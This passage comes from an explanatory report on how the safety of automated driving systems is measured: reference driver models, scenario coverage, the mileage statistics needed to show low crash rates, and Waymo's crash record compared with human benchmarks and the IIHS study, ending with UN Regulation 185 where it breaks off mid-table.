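where *u* is the ego vehicle's speed and *w* is the other car's. It allows for a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and comfortable braking at 4 metres per second squared, even if the other car brakes at 7. At 108 and 72 km/h, the distance is about 108 metres, so nearly any cut-in triggers some braking. If a collision is close, the model can brake at up to 6 metres per second squared.

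The next table applies all three criteria to the concrete scenario, assuming lanes 3.5 metres wide and cars 1.9 metres wide. The other car starts to move across when it is 23 metres ahead, and the gap has shrunk to 12 metres by the time its tyre reaches the regulation's line.

| Criterion | When braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for cut-ins | 0.35 seconds after the tyre reaches the line | Avoids the collision by about 0.2 metres |
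| Careful and competent driver | 0.43 seconds after | Hits the other car at a closing speed of about 5 metres per second |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0.35 seconds before | Avoids the collision with comfortable braking |

This crash was unpreventable by the careful and competent driver's standard, but the system should have prevented it by the other two. The system would presumably fail, because the formula is a requirement and the simulated drivers are only guidance. If the other car moved across at half the speed, and the gap was still 12 metres when its tyre reached the line, the careful and competent driver would start braking 0.3 seconds before then and would also avoid the collision.

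### How often the benchmarks disagree

De Gelder and Op den Camp compared four reference drivers on the same simulated motorway scenarios. They built one from the regulation's cut-in formula and added another that follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that keep a car safe under stated assumptions. The RSS driver brakes when its forward and sideways distances to another vehicle both become too short. The scenarios included cut-outs, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one. The table gives the number of collisions.

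| Reference driver | 3,620 cut-ins | 8,190 cut-outs | 4,820 cases of the vehicle ahead braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for cut-ins | 349 | 195 | 2,202 |
| Careful and competent driver | 538 | 65 | 1,303 |
| RSS | 266 | 21 | 6 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 387 | 23 | 15 |

In at least 272 of the cut-ins, the careful and competent driver model crashed and the RSS model didn't. If an automated driving system (ADS) crashed in one of those, whether the crash counted as a failure would depend on the benchmark. The differences between the models are much larger when the vehicle ahead brakes, because the two models with the most collisions don't account for its deceleration and start braking too late. The cut-in formula also wasn't designed for that situation.

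These totals aren't crash rates. The researchers ran each recorded manoeuvre with ten different gaps, the shortest of which the ego vehicle would cover in 0.2 seconds. In some of the cut-in collisions, the other vehicle hit the ego vehicle from the side.

The results also don't show which benchmark is most like a good human driver. Olleja and colleagues tested this using 38 near-crashes from SHRP2 in which a driver had braked in time to avoid a vehicle cutting in. They reconstructed each event and replaced the human's braking with the responses of the regulation's two simulated drivers.

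The careful and competent driver model typically braked 0.5 seconds later than the human and crashed in three of the 38 events. Without any braking, 24 of the events would have ended in a crash, so the model failed in one in eight of the cases that needed a response. In all three crashes, the other car moved across quickly. The model takes the same time to react however urgent the situation is, which is also why it failed in the worked example.

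The Fuzzy Safety Model didn't crash, but it typically braked 0.7 seconds before the human did. In one event, it braked for a car still two lanes away. A system required to match the model might have to avoid crashes that no human could, because the model sometimes brakes for harmless drifting that happens to come before a real cut-in. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) points out that an overly careful reference driver would also make automated cars less useful as transport.

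Two thirds of the human drivers in the sample were under 35, and the study had excluded events in which distraction played a part. Olleja and colleagues think these drivers were about average or slightly worse, which makes it harder to defend a model in which a supposedly careful driver brakes late. They conclude that both models need substantial improvement before they belong in a regulation.

City traffic is also a problem because rule-based benchmarks such as RSS and the careful and competent driver handle only one to three interacting road users, according to *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The paper proposes learning a reference driver model from a large set of human driving data. Such a model could cover busier scenes, but a manufacturer whose system failed the test would find the result harder to check than one calculated from a formula.

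### Waymo's reference driver

Waymo needed a benchmark for pedestrians, cyclists and junctions, which the UN models don't cover. Its model, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), represents a sober driver who always looks at the hazard, which no real driver does.

NIEON's response time depends on how quickly the situation develops:

response time = *a* + *b* × *r*

where *r* is the time between the start and the end of the surprising event, and *a* and *b* come from data on human drivers. The idea, which *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains, is that drivers react once they have gathered enough evidence that their expectations were wrong. A car that swerves across provides the evidence sooner than one that drifts, so NIEON reacts sooner. This is the sensitivity to urgency that the careful and competent driver lacks.

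NIEON can also steer. The simulation tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result, whereas a human would have to choose without knowing how each would end. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, replacing the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake with NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. That is a demanding standard for an average driver, but a very good ADS may also need to prevent the crashes that NIEON would have prevented.

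Before starting driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo compared its system with NIEON in more than 13,000 concrete scenarios. In each one, another road user does something surprising and the car has to respond. About 48% involve a pedestrian or cyclist. In one, a pedestrian jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck into the car's path, which is a harder version of the scenario with the pedestrian behind the van.

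Waymo builds most of the scenarios from sensor data recorded on a test track, adjusting the other road users' positions or speeds to make a collision more likely. The simulation also adds a computing delay for each software module, set at the 95th percentile of the module's computing times on the road. To check the simulator, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with soft dummies, and the simulation must produce at least as many collisions as the track tests do.

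Waymo divides the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. In each group, and for vehicles and vulnerable road users overall, its system must do at least as well as NIEON at avoiding both collisions in general and collisions that risk serious injury. A crash between vehicles counts as a serious injury risk if the estimated chance of a serious injury is at least 5%. The threshold is 10% for adult pedestrians and for cyclists, and 1.5% for children. Waymo also gives NIEON a faster response time in the pedestrian and cyclist groups, which makes those tests stricter.

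Kusano and colleagues report that the system met the criterion on both counts, but they don't publish the numbers of collisions, so outsiders can't tell whether it passed narrowly or easily.

Comparing totals also changes which failures count. Suppose NIEON crashes in 20 of a group's 300 scenarios and the ADS crashes in 18. The ADS passes, even if 10 of its crashes are ones that NIEON avoided. If the rule applied to each scenario separately, as in the UN regulation, those 10 would all be failures. Kusano and colleagues argue that beating the model in every variation isn't feasible, partly because NIEON always picks the best manoeuvre. The groups limit how far good results in one kind of conflict can offset bad results in another, but good results can still offset bad ones within a group.

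The benchmark can also change when the system does. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new release braked early and hard where the old one had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. The new release had more simulated collisions, but its different approach also changed the time at which NIEON began to react. Measured against NIEON, the difference was a single collision. Waymo accepted the release because it still met the criterion and behaved more cautiously.

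*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), a paper on the fatal-crash reconstructions, distinguishes avoiding a conflict from avoiding a collision once the conflict has begun. Waymo's scenario tests measure only the response to a conflict. In the case of the child in Santa Monica, such a test could show whether the car braked as well as an attentive human would have, but not whether it should have approached the school more slowly.

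In June 2026, Waymo announced ReD, a reference driver it developed with Delft University of Technology and now uses to assess how well its system avoids crashes (Waymo, 2026). ReD relies on active inference, a theory in which a driver constantly predicts what will happen and acts to make unwanted outcomes less likely. Engadget's *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* reports that Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, hopes ReD will help the industry agree on a shared approach. For now, Waymo is testing its own system against a benchmark it helped build. Results against ReD and NIEON aren't directly comparable, because the same ADS could do better against one than the other.

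### The space between test points

The number of possible tests grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A cut-in with five parameters (two speeds, two distances and a sideways speed) and ten values for each has 100,000 combinations. The UN regulation lists seven more that could matter, such as lane width, road condition, lighting and weather. With ten values for each of those as well, there are a trillion combinations. At a thousand simulations per second, running them all would take about 32 years.

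Even a full grid can miss failures. If the system fails in a region that spans half a grid step in each of the five original parameters, the chance that the region contains a test point is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Passing at gaps of 12 and 14 metres is good evidence about 13 metres if the system is a simple braking formula, because more room always helps. A trained network may still fail at 13 metres. The PlanT 2.0 planner, for example, handled roadworks perfectly with cones in place but not after researchers removed them.

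Random sampling gives a clearer statistical result. If a system passes 10,000 randomly chosen cut-in tests without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to cut-ins drawn from the same distribution, and it still allows for up to about three failures in every 10,000.

A less demanding goal is to test every pair of parameter values at least once. Twelve parameters with ten values each have 6,600 such pairs, and each test covers 66 of them, so a few hundred well-chosen tests are enough. These tests can miss failures that occur only with a particular combination of three values. In the worked example, whether the careful and competent driver crashed depended on the gap, the closing speed and the sideways speed together.

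Waymo groups similar situations and tests representatives of each group. For example, if a car pulls out of a driveway on the right, it shouldn't matter whether the road has two lanes in the car's direction or five. Testing every possible appearance of every object could require hundreds or thousands of times as many scenarios, so Waymo relies on separate perception tests to show that appearance makes little difference. It also checks that each group is informative by slowing down or speeding up NIEON's reactions. If NIEON's collision rate hardly changes, the scenarios are so easy or so hard that they don't distinguish good drivers from bad ones, and engineers add more scenarios.

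Euro NCAP's protocol for *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions* also tests cars beyond its standard test points. An "extended range" varies the speed of the car or the target, and a "robustness layer" adds further complications. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune a car to a few published values.

The choice of parameters can hide failures before any sampling begins. De Gelder and Op den Camp replayed recorded manoeuvres, then replaced each with a simplified version described by a few parameters, and checked whether the same tests failed. The UN regulation describes a braking vehicle by its initial speed, final speed and deceleration. Under most criteria, that version missed many of the failures caused by the recorded braking. A version with five parameters, derived statistically from the recordings, reproduced the failures best. Adding parameters makes a scenario more accurate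 but leaves more combinations to cover. The researchers recommend that the regulation require manufacturers to justify their choice of parameters.

Parameter grids also capture little about how road users are arranged. A test set might include every speed and every gap but never a cyclist between a parked van and an overtaking bus. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* proposes measuring coverage with graphs, which can represent road users as points and relationships such as "following" or "beside" as links. Testers can then look for arrangements that occur in traffic but not in their tests, though they would still miss relationships that the graph doesn't record.

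### Scenarios nobody listed

Every coverage measure compares the tests with some description of what could happen, and that description can be incomplete. Waymo checked its database of situations against 419 simulated collisions, which showed what might have happened on its test drives if the human driver hadn't taken over. It didn't find 106 of them (25%) in the database, and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways.

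This was after Waymo had combined expert analysis, crash data and its scenarios from suburban Phoenix, and had studied how San Francisco's traffic differed. From that study, Waymo correctly predicted several new hazards, such as pedestrians stepping out of crowds and scooter riders suddenly leaving a crosswalk. Waymo added scenarios for the 106 missing events, but that doesn't show how complete the list then was. The share of missing situations in the next batch of events would be better evidence, but Kusano and colleagues don't report it.

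Statisticians can use a single batch of events to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new type. It is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events. If 400 events included 40 types that each appeared once, about one in ten future events would be of a new type. The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide events into types, and it works only while traffic and the car's operational design domain (ODD) stay the same. When a service expands to a new city, as Waymo's did, engineers have to start the count again.

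## How rare crashes are measured

How often a car crashes in ordinary traffic depends on how well it handles each danger and how often that danger comes up. Scenario tests measure only the first, and only for the dangers that engineers chose. The direct way to measure the crash rate is to drive on public roads and count crashes. But US roads had only 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a test fleet could drive for years without killing anyone and still be more dangerous than human drivers.

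### How many miles without a death are enough

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its fatality rate is no higher than the human one. If deaths occur independently at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of no deaths is

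*P* = *e*^(−*λn*)

where *λ* is the number of deaths per mile and *n* is the number of miles. The fleet has to drive until a record without deaths would be unlikely for a car that is only as safe as human drivers. At the usual 95% confidence level, "unlikely" means a probability of 5%, so

*n* = −ln(0.05)/*λ* = 3.00/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock used a binomial formula, which treats each mile as a separate trial, and got the same answer. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that many miles.

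This is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. The same calculation requires 435 million miles after one death and 578 million after two. The requirement also depends on the human death rate, which changes over time. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which would lower the requirement with no deaths to about 224 million miles.

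Showing that a car is safer than human drivers usually takes many more miles. Kalra and Paddock found that a fleet with 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of demonstrating the improvement, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths per mile would need far fewer miles, with a better than 80% chance of demonstrating some improvement within 578 million.

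Injuries are far more common than deaths, at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet could show that it matches that rate by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury. Showing a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles. Operators can therefore measure injury rates years before they can measure death rates.

These figures all assume that the same system drives every mile. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), points out that they also assume the car's use doesn't change. Neither assumption holds for a growing robotaxi service. When Waymo had driven about 170 million miles, it was adding just over 4 million a week. At that pace, a fleet takes more than a year to drive 275 million miles, and in that time the company may update its software repeatedly and open in new cities. Strictly speaking, each update restarts the count. In practice,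 operators add up the miles from all versions and rely on simulation and scenario tests to show that the latest one isn't worse.

### Testing dangerous moments more often

A simulator can drive far more miles than a fleet, but it would spend nearly all of them on uneventful traffic. Engineers can avoid this with *importance sampling*. They make dangerous situations more common in the test than on the road, then give each crash less weight to compensate:

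crash rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *c* × *p*/*q*

where *n* is the number of test drives, *c* is 1 if a drive ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, *p* is the real probability of the situation, and *q* is its probability in the test.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in one of every 10,000 drives. The car hits her in 2% of those cases and never crashes otherwise, so it has two crashes per million drives. An ordinary simulation would need about 50 million drives to produce 100 crashes. In the accelerated test, she steps out in half of the drives, so the car hits her about 100 times in only 10,000 drives, one five-thousandth as many. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002/10,000, again two per million.

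Real traffic has no single setting that makes it more dangerous, so in a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding simulated vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres when these would challenge the car most. This reduced the necessary driving by orders of magnitude. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Feng, used this approach to test Autoware, the open-source driving system. They estimated that it crashes about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. A system this unsafe hardly needs an accelerated test, since 30,000 miles of ordinary simulation would produce about 90 crashes. The method saves much more work on a car that crashes as rarely as people do.

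The weights are accurate only if the traffic model estimates real-world probabilities correctly. If pedestrians actually step out in one of every 2,000 drives, the true crash rate in the example is five times the estimate. Running more simulations would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct this error.

Liu and colleagues checked their model by running it without Autoware, so that all the cars had simulated human drivers. These drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records, and the mix of crash types was similar to Ann Arbor's. This is good evidence that the model reproduces how often people crash into each other, but weaker evidence that it reproduces how they would react to an unfamiliar car, such as one that stops unexpectedly at a roundabout, as Autoware did.

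A poor choice of test situations can also make the estimate unstable. If the car in the example crashed once in the 5,000 drives without a pedestrian, that crash would have a weight of about 2, which is 10,000 times the weight of each of the other crashes. It would raise the estimate from two crashes per million drives to about 200.

### Near misses

Because crashes are rare, engineers also count near misses, which are much more common. The usual measure is time to collision. For crossing paths, they also use *post-encroachment time*, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. Hard braking is the easiest to record because detecting it requires only the car's own speed.

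Near-miss data distinguishes between drives with the same crash count. If one car stops 5 metres short of a pedestrian and another stops 20 centimetres short, neither crashes, but the second had almost no margin for error.

Each measure also misses some kinds of dangerous driving. A car that follows another at 30 metres per second with a gap of 5 metres has an infinite time to collision as long as both keep the same speed, although it would almost certainly crash if the leader braked hard. A car that fails to notice pedestrians would not brake hard for them, so a count of hard-braking events would not reveal the failure.

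To estimate crashes from near misses, engineers also need to know what share of near misses end in a crash. In the SHRP2 recordings of human drivers, about one in 230 dangerous cut-ins ended in a crash. The ratio could be very different for an automated car because it reacts differently. For example, if a software update halved a car's near misses from 20 to 10 per 10,000 miles but raised the share that end in a crash from one in 400 to one in 100, the car would crash twice as often.

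*Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score called FutureRisk. It starts with the time a driver would need to react and brake, which a neural network then lengthens or shortens by up to a factor of two depending on the situation. FutureRisk matched the collision labels in two sets of simulated drives better than older measures did.

That is weak evidence that near misses predict crashes. The score uses the complete path of every road user, including any collision, and its main training target is above zero only if the vehicles' bounding boxes overlap, so a high score for a drive that ended in a collision shows that the method detects collisions. A stronger test would compare near-miss and crash rates on the road across several fleets, but only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate for driverless cars in the US.

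### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo's crash rate means little without a human rate to compare it with. The national average would be misleading because Waymo's cars drive mostly on busy city streets. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds a benchmark from police crash records and traffic-volume data. To match Waymo's driving, the benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates and excludes freeways. Waymo uses this method for its public safety data.

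Even within a county, some streets are much more dangerous than others. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 4.8, the rate human drivers would have if they split their driving the same way. Waymo adjusts its benchmark this way using small map areas. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the traffic data are annual averages.

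The benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a driverless fleet reports every crash that one of its cars has, even if the other vehicle belongs to someone else. In 2022, the US had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing the fleet with the crash rate would make it look almost twice as dangerous as comparing it with the crashed-vehicle rate.

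Another correction accounts for crashes that people never report. Federal researchers estimate that the police don't hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the human rate of reported injury crashes by 0.68, which raises it from 2.56 to 3.77 per million miles. Driverless operators, by contrast, must report to NHTSA every crash with an alleged injury under a standing order.

Finally, the comparison ignores fault. If a speeding driver hits a Waymo car waiting at a red light and someone is hurt, the crash counts toward Waymo's crash rate. The same rule applies to the human benchmark, which includes every vehicle in a crash. This avoids arguments about blame, but it means even a perfect driver would have a crash rate above zero.

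### Waymo's record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives Waymo's own comparison, in crashed vehicles per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
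| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag inflates in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The rates correspond to about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 expected from the benchmark, a reduction of about 82%. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74%.

The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404. It had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians (expected 93) and 9 with cyclists (expected 65). It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of its injury crashes, and careful driving can do less to prevent them when the other driver fails to brake.

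Raw crash counts can mislead when a fleet is growing. Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crashes per mile fell.

Waymo combines data from all its software versions because splitting it would make each estimate less certain. Earlier snapshots give some idea of the trend. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% at about 170 million miles and, according to Waymo (2026), still 82% at just over 220 million. If the human benchmark stayed about the same, the reduction over the miles driven between those two totals must also have been roughly 82%, which rules out a large, lasting decline in safety over that period.

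A brief lapse in safety could still have little effect on the overall figure. Suppose one software version drove 4 million miles, about a week's driving for the fleet, and had injury crashes at the same rate as human drivers. That would add about 12 crashes to the 183, and the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%.

### An independent check

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, published a comparison that handles unreported crashes differently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) left the human figures unchanged and removed minor incidents from the driverless ones. They read the written account of each crash that operators had reported to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Of the 736 crashes, 159 met or possibly met this standard.

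Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. These results are close to those Waymo has reported, although the researchers used a different method and built their own human benchmark.

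The two studies disagree most about San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's overall crash rate there was only 35% lower than that of human drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting might explain this. The choice of human benchmark probably matters too. The next table gives human drivers' injury crashes per million miles in each study, after removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes.

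| Area | Waymo's benchmark, uncorrected | IIHS benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The benchmarks are nearly identical in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high. The most likely reason is that the IIHS researchers used the whole urbanised area around the city, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, many of which are in the dense centre.

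This choice affects the overall figure because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo's benchmark predicts. If Waymo had used the IIHS rate there, corrected for unreported crashes, its reduction in San Francisco would fall from 90% to about 64%, and its overall reduction from 82% to about 71%. The lower figures still show a large advantage for Waymo, and they probably understate it, since they compare Waymo's driving in a crowded city with human driving that includes the suburbs.

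Other differences between the two groups of drivers remain in the IIHS comparison. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. This suggests that Waymo drove more on slow streets, which probably favours it in the comparison. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, which probably counts against it.

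A more serious weakness is that operators write the accounts themselves. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify the same kind of reports and checked the results against the recorded points of contact. In 26 crashes, the points of contact indicated that the automated car had run into the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way from the operators' accounts. The IIHS researchers read each case themselves in pairs or threes, so they may have done better than the model. They also counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

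### Empty cars and average drivers

Robotaxis often drive empty, with no occupants who could be injured in a crash. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty Waymo. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger.

Jang estimated how much empty driverless cars affect injury comparisons. In the crashes he compared, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving a driverless car and 66% of those involving a human driver. When the driverless car had an occupant, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. They account for a smaller share of the reduction in injury crashes per mile, since most of that reduction comes from having fewer crashes.

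Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in crashes that set off an airbag is also 82%. The pedestrian figures support Waymo's case, because how badly a car injures a pedestrian doesn't depend on whether anyone is inside it.

Critics also object to using the average human crash rate as the standard, because it includes crashes by people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA called it a "way too low" bar. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it doesn't make a car safe, but they consider it a legitimate comparison with how people actually drive. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive people because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It therefore uses NIEON, its model of an attentive driver, only in simulated scenarios.

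Liability claims reflect responsibility better than crash counts do, because an insurer normally pays only if its customer is liable. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that compared claims against Waymo with those against human drivers. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, so Waymo's newer cars explain very little of the gap. The insurer Swiss Re led the study, but Waymo collaborated on it.

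### What the record shows about deaths

The human fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles counts deaths instead of vehicles and includes freeways, so it isn't the right benchmark for Waymo. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo's first 50 million miles would have included about one fatal crash. There were none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

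By June 2026, the expected number of fatal crashes had risen to about six. On this rough benchmark, Waymo could show a lower rate only if its cars had been in at most one, whoever was at fault. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths and says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

Waymo does publish a combined figure for crashes causing serious injury or death, about three compared with an expected 58. This makes a high death rate unlikely, although Waymo leaves a case out of the figure until it obtains the police report. The size of the reduction in deaths alone can't be determined from the combined figure. Reductions vary with severity, from 82% for injury crashes to 95% for serious ones, and there is no reason to assume that deaths match either number exactly.

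Waymo also cites its simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. But these simulations include only crashes that people had, so they can't show whether an automated car would cause deaths in ways that people rarely do.

### Violations that injure nobody

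In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall over cars illegally passing school buses, at a time when its injury rate was far below that of human drivers. In November 2026, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted, Fortune reported that month.

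Neither problem could have shown up in the injury statistics. If a car passes a school bus without hitting a child, there is no crash to report. The freeway incidents would have been left out anyway, because Waymo's published rates cover only surface streets. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough freeway miles for a separate analysis.

Even if such violations led to injuries, the average would barely change. Suppose a car that illegally passes a school bus has a one-in-1,000 chance of hitting a child. A hundred violations would cause 0.1 injuries on average, compared with 183 injury crashes in the whole record. But a one-in-1,000 risk of hitting a child is unacceptable when the car could stop.

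A rate per mile is also the wrong measure for this kind of fault, because most miles don't include a stopped school bus. If a fleet meets 1,000 stopped buses in 10 million miles and illegally passes 20 of them, it has only two violations per million miles, but it has passed 2% of the buses it was required to stop for. To calculate that percentage, a regulator needs the total number of stopped buses the cars met, which crash reports don't include.

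The federal data also rarely include delays caused by a car blocking emergency vehicles, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. It reports that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. A crash would have counted if another driver had hit the stationary car, but a delay in reaching a patient doesn't.

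After the IIHS study, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway safety officials, argued that people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reported. This is sound advice about crash rates, since one crash is very weak evidence of how often crashes happen. It is less convincing for traffic violations. A video of a person illegally passing a school bus is evidence about that person, but every car in a driverless fleet may run the same software, so one video can reveal a fault that they all share. Engineers can check for the fault by recreating the situation.

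### Other operators

The other US operators have to report their crashes but not their miles, so nobody outside the companies can calculate comparable crash rates for them (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). In the IIHS sample, Cruise had 50 crashes that were, or may have been, serious enough to report to the police, and Zoox had 10, including those with a human supervisor. Zoox may have driven more safely than Cruise or may have driven much less.

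General Motors' subsidiary Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. In the IIHS sample, 29% of Cruise's driverless crashes were side-on collisions, compared with 17% of Waymo's, and 12% happened while a vehicle was reversing, compared with 2%. But Teoh and colleagues warn that a larger share doesn't necessarily mean a higher rate. If a company eliminates its rear-end crashes, every other type becomes a larger share of those that remain.

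Jang used these shares to compare automated and human driving without knowing the mileage. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle, such as hitting a pole, was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes he included. Crashes where one vehicle turned across another's path also made up a smaller share. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was the rear vehicle about 0.12 times as often as it was the front one, whereas human drivers are equally likely to be in either position.

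The results cover every company that files reports, but they mostly describe Waymo, which had 79% of the driverless crashes in the comparison. Without Waymo's crashes, the rear-end ratio was 0.14, but the confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.45.

Companies also fill in the federal form differently. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects only the reports marked "none" gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined. Towing is also a misleading measure of damage. Across all the reports, only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle was towed in 159, but a company may tow a car with a broken sensor that a person would have driven home.

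Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring operators to report monthly mileage for each location, separately for driverless and supervised cars. Researchers could then calculate each company's crash rate and check whether it rises when a service enters a new city.

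## What regulators require now

On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, two sets of rules for automated driving systems (ADS). Both rely mainly on evidence that manufacturers collect about their own systems.

### One approach, two treaties

The forum needed two texts because countries check new cars in different ways. In the EU, the UK and Japan, a government authority has to approve a new type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Regulation 185 is for these countries and falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals, so a system approved in Germany shouldn't need a second approval in Japan. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the government steps in later if something seems wrong. The US belongs only to the later 1998 agreement, which covers the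 GTR.

A GTR has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that members should start doing so after the vote, and must give the forum their reasons in writing if they can't adopt the text. Two weeks before the vote, a proposed amendment replaced a reference to the approval authority with the word "assessment" in one of the GTR's paragraphs on testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The likely reason is that a country where manufacturers certify their own vehicles has no such authority.

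The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 agreement of Regulation 185 on July 30, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. No manufacturer can hold an approval under it before then. UN News reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, which is wrong for Regulation 185.

### What the manufacturer has to show

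Under Regulation 185, the assessor examines the manufacturer as well as the car. The manufacturer needs an audited *safety management system*, the procedures and responsibilities it uses to control risks throughout the driving system's life. An audit can find faults that a test drive might miss. For example, a reviewer could have questioned Uber's one-second delay in emergency braking long before the Tempe crash.

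The manufacturer also describes the system, its operational design domain (ODD), and what the car does when something fails, such as relying on backup components or switching off some functions. If the car can't continue, it has to reach a *mitigated risk condition*, such as stopping on the shoulder. The ODD determines much of the testing, so two cars approved under the same regulation may have passed very different tests.

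The most important document is the safety case. Sidley calls it the draft GTR's "center of gravity" and describes it as a set of claims, arguments and evidence meant to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. This table shows what part of a safety case for a city robotaxi might contain. All the figures are invented.

| Claim | Evidence from the manufacturer | What an assessor might ask |
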